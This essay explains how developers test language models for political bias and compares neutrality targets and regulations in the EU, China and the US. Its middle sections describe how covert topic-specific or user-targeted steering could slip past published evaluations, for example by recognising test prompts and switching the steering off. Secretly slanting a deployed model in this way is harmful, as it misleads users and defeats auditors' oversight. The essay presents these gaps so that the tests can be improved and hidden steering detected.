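Developers publish tests of political balance that need only a model's answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one built from 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same request from opposite sides, such as a case for the Democrats' health policy and a case for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported, so three careful paragraphs for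 one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models acknowledged the other side much less often. Opus 4.1 did so most, at 46%. The differences in even-handedness between the top four models mean little. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other on only 85% of pairs. As graders, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92%, with their largest disagreement over Llama 4, but they applied different standards of fairness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

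Newer models score higher. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave its Claude 5.5 models an even-handedness score of 99% in October 2026. In the site's own small test, two of these models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 mirror-prompt pairs. Even a perfect result on 36 pairs would be consistent with a true rate of about 92%, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's score.

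OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. For each of 100 topics it has five questions, running from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
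- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal wording produced more bias than charged conservative wording. OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

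### What these tests would miss

Steering limited to one topic would barely change a model's average score. Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs, nine per topic. If an operator slanted a model so heavily on immigration that it failed all nine, its overall score would fall by at most 0.7 percentage points. Publishing a score for each topic would make such steering easier to detect.

Paired prompts may also be a poor way to detect gentle steering, because many of them tell the model which side to argue, and a strong instruction can mask the steering's effect. OpenAI's neutral questions should be more sensitive to gentle steering, but there are only about 100 of them.

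Neither test could detect steering aimed only at certain users. Anthropic has published its prompts so that others can repeat the test, but an operator could also recognise them and turn the steering off. Anthropic's test covers single answers, mainly on American politics, and OpenAI's leaves out answers that use web search.

Hidden steering by topic has a real precedent. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced safeguards that would make the model less useful to people developing rival frontier models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would use methods such as steering vectors, changes to the prompt or light retraining. They limited the model's ability and did not concern politics. After criticism, Anthropic switched within two days to a classifier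 like those it used for other restricted subjects, where it tells users when a weaker model takes over. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that an earlier version had described the original safeguards. The public learned about the original safeguards because Anthropic disclosed them. A test of general ability would probably have missed them because they affected few requests.

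### Finding a slant without finding its cause

Testing a model's answers can show that it favours one side, but the cause could be its training data, later training, a system prompt, web search or steering. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test by the research studio Convovo. Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%.

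Both models searched the web. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. The sources may have caused Grok's preference, or the preference may have influenced which sources it looked for. OpenAI responded that the researchers had used its developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The same model can have different prompts and settings in a developer interface and in a consumer app, so an audit of one may not apply to the other.

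Results also depend on the type of question. An earlier Grok had scored 96% on Anthropic's test, which consists mostly of requests for help with arguments. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still recommend the same party whenever a user insists that it pick one.

Outsiders can get closer to the cause with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because they can run a clean copy themselves and compare it with the host's version. Suppose the clean copy completes a certain sentence with "undocumented" 80% of the time and the host's version does so in 50 of 100 attempts. The expected number is 80, with a standard error of 4, so chance is not a plausible explanation and the host must have changed something. The change could be a hidden prompt, compressed weights or a steering vector, and only someone with access to the host's system could tell which.

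### Competing ideas of neutrality

Cintas and colleagues ask who should determine which personas are desirable. Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. A neutral model would explain the issue without taking a side. A balanced model would make the best case for each side. A model that matched the population would answer as the public does, and one that let users choose an outlook would answer from that outlook.

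One argument for neutrality is that a large part of the population now uses models from a few companies, and most users haven't asked for those companies' opinions. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer in a way that doesn't identify it as liberal or conservative. But a model needs some term for immigrants who lack legal status, and both "undocumented" and "illegal" suggest a side. Neutrality also requires a judgment about which questions are open. A model can reasonably decline to give a verdict on the minimum wage, but it would mislead users if it did the same when asked whether vaccines cause autism.

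Balance gives users more information, including the strongest arguments against their own view, and is easier to test. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the sides. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", and it has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. The range of views also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that, in a study of about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues, all the models except Grok usually came out near the middle of Swedish politics, which is not the middle of American politics. Kim and colleagues also distinguish balance from fairness. Some researchers want models to represent a broad spectrum of views, while others think fairness should mean shifting power towards people whose views are rarely heard.

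If models match public opinion, developers don't choose which views the models express, and surveys can supply the target. But if 60% of people support a higher minimum wage, a model could match them by always supporting it, by supporting it in 60% of conversations, or by telling everyone that opinion is split 60 to 40. The first ignores the minority, and the second gives people different advice at random. Only the third seems acceptable, and it amounts to reporting a poll. Someone also has to decide which population to match. GPT-6.1 Sol's choices did not follow local opinion, since it recommended the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. Majorities can also be wrong about facts or unjust to minorities.

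Letting users choose the values a model expresses respects their judgment, and steering could make that choice practical through a visible control that anyone can adjust. Anthropic already lets businesses that build on its models configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. But people may choose to hear only what they already believe. Most will probably never touch the control, so the developer still has to pick a default.

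The most defensible default is probably to present competing views fairly where informed people disagree, follow the evidence where it is clear, and offer other outlooks on request. People will still argue about which questions belong in which group. A company can defend any of the four targets only if it discloses which one it has chosen. Users can't correct for a slant they don't know about, and the company can't say they chose an outlook that someone else selected in secret.

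### Rules in the European Union, China and the United States

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025 and carries fines for companies of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It applies whatever the technology, so it could cover a steering vector. But it applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would struggle to show this for a slight bias, given how little hidden persuasion changed people's views in the eight-week experiment.

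The Act also treats systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. An operator secretly slanting a general chatbot would be unlikely to declare that intention. The Act separately requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but this does not include telling them how anyone has altered its activations.

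China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate what a public service produces. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. These rules apply whatever method a provider uses, so steering a model against the official line would break them. Services capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the government. Providers also have a general duty to improve transparency, but the measures don't specifically require them to tell users about steering. They don't cover models that organisations develop or use without offering them to the public in China.

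A US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. Of the three sets of rules, this one applies most clearly to hidden political steering, since it covers any method and makes an exception for disclosure. But it does not apply to the chatbots that companies sell to the public.

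The order would also be hard to enforce against a vendor that lied. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 that has agencies ask vendors for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. Agencies can ask for more detail, including system prompts, bias evaluations and changes made by companies that resell another developer's model. A truthful account of those changes should reveal a host's steering vector. But the order told the office to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights, and without the weights an agency can't compare the running model with a clean copy.

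A government that requires neutrality also gets to define it. China's measures openly prescribe a set of values. The American order prohibits ideological judgments in general, but its only named example of an ideological dogma is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. Scholars disagree about how much these concepts explain, but a vendor might reasonably conclude that a model that takes them seriously puts its contract at greater risk than one that dismisses them. Supporters can reply that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that the order leaves other customers free to buy something else. That freedom means less if companies sell one model to everyone, because a company that wants federal contracts then has a reason to adjust the model the public uses too. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised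 its work on even-handedness as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", though the timing doesn't show that the order changed Claude.
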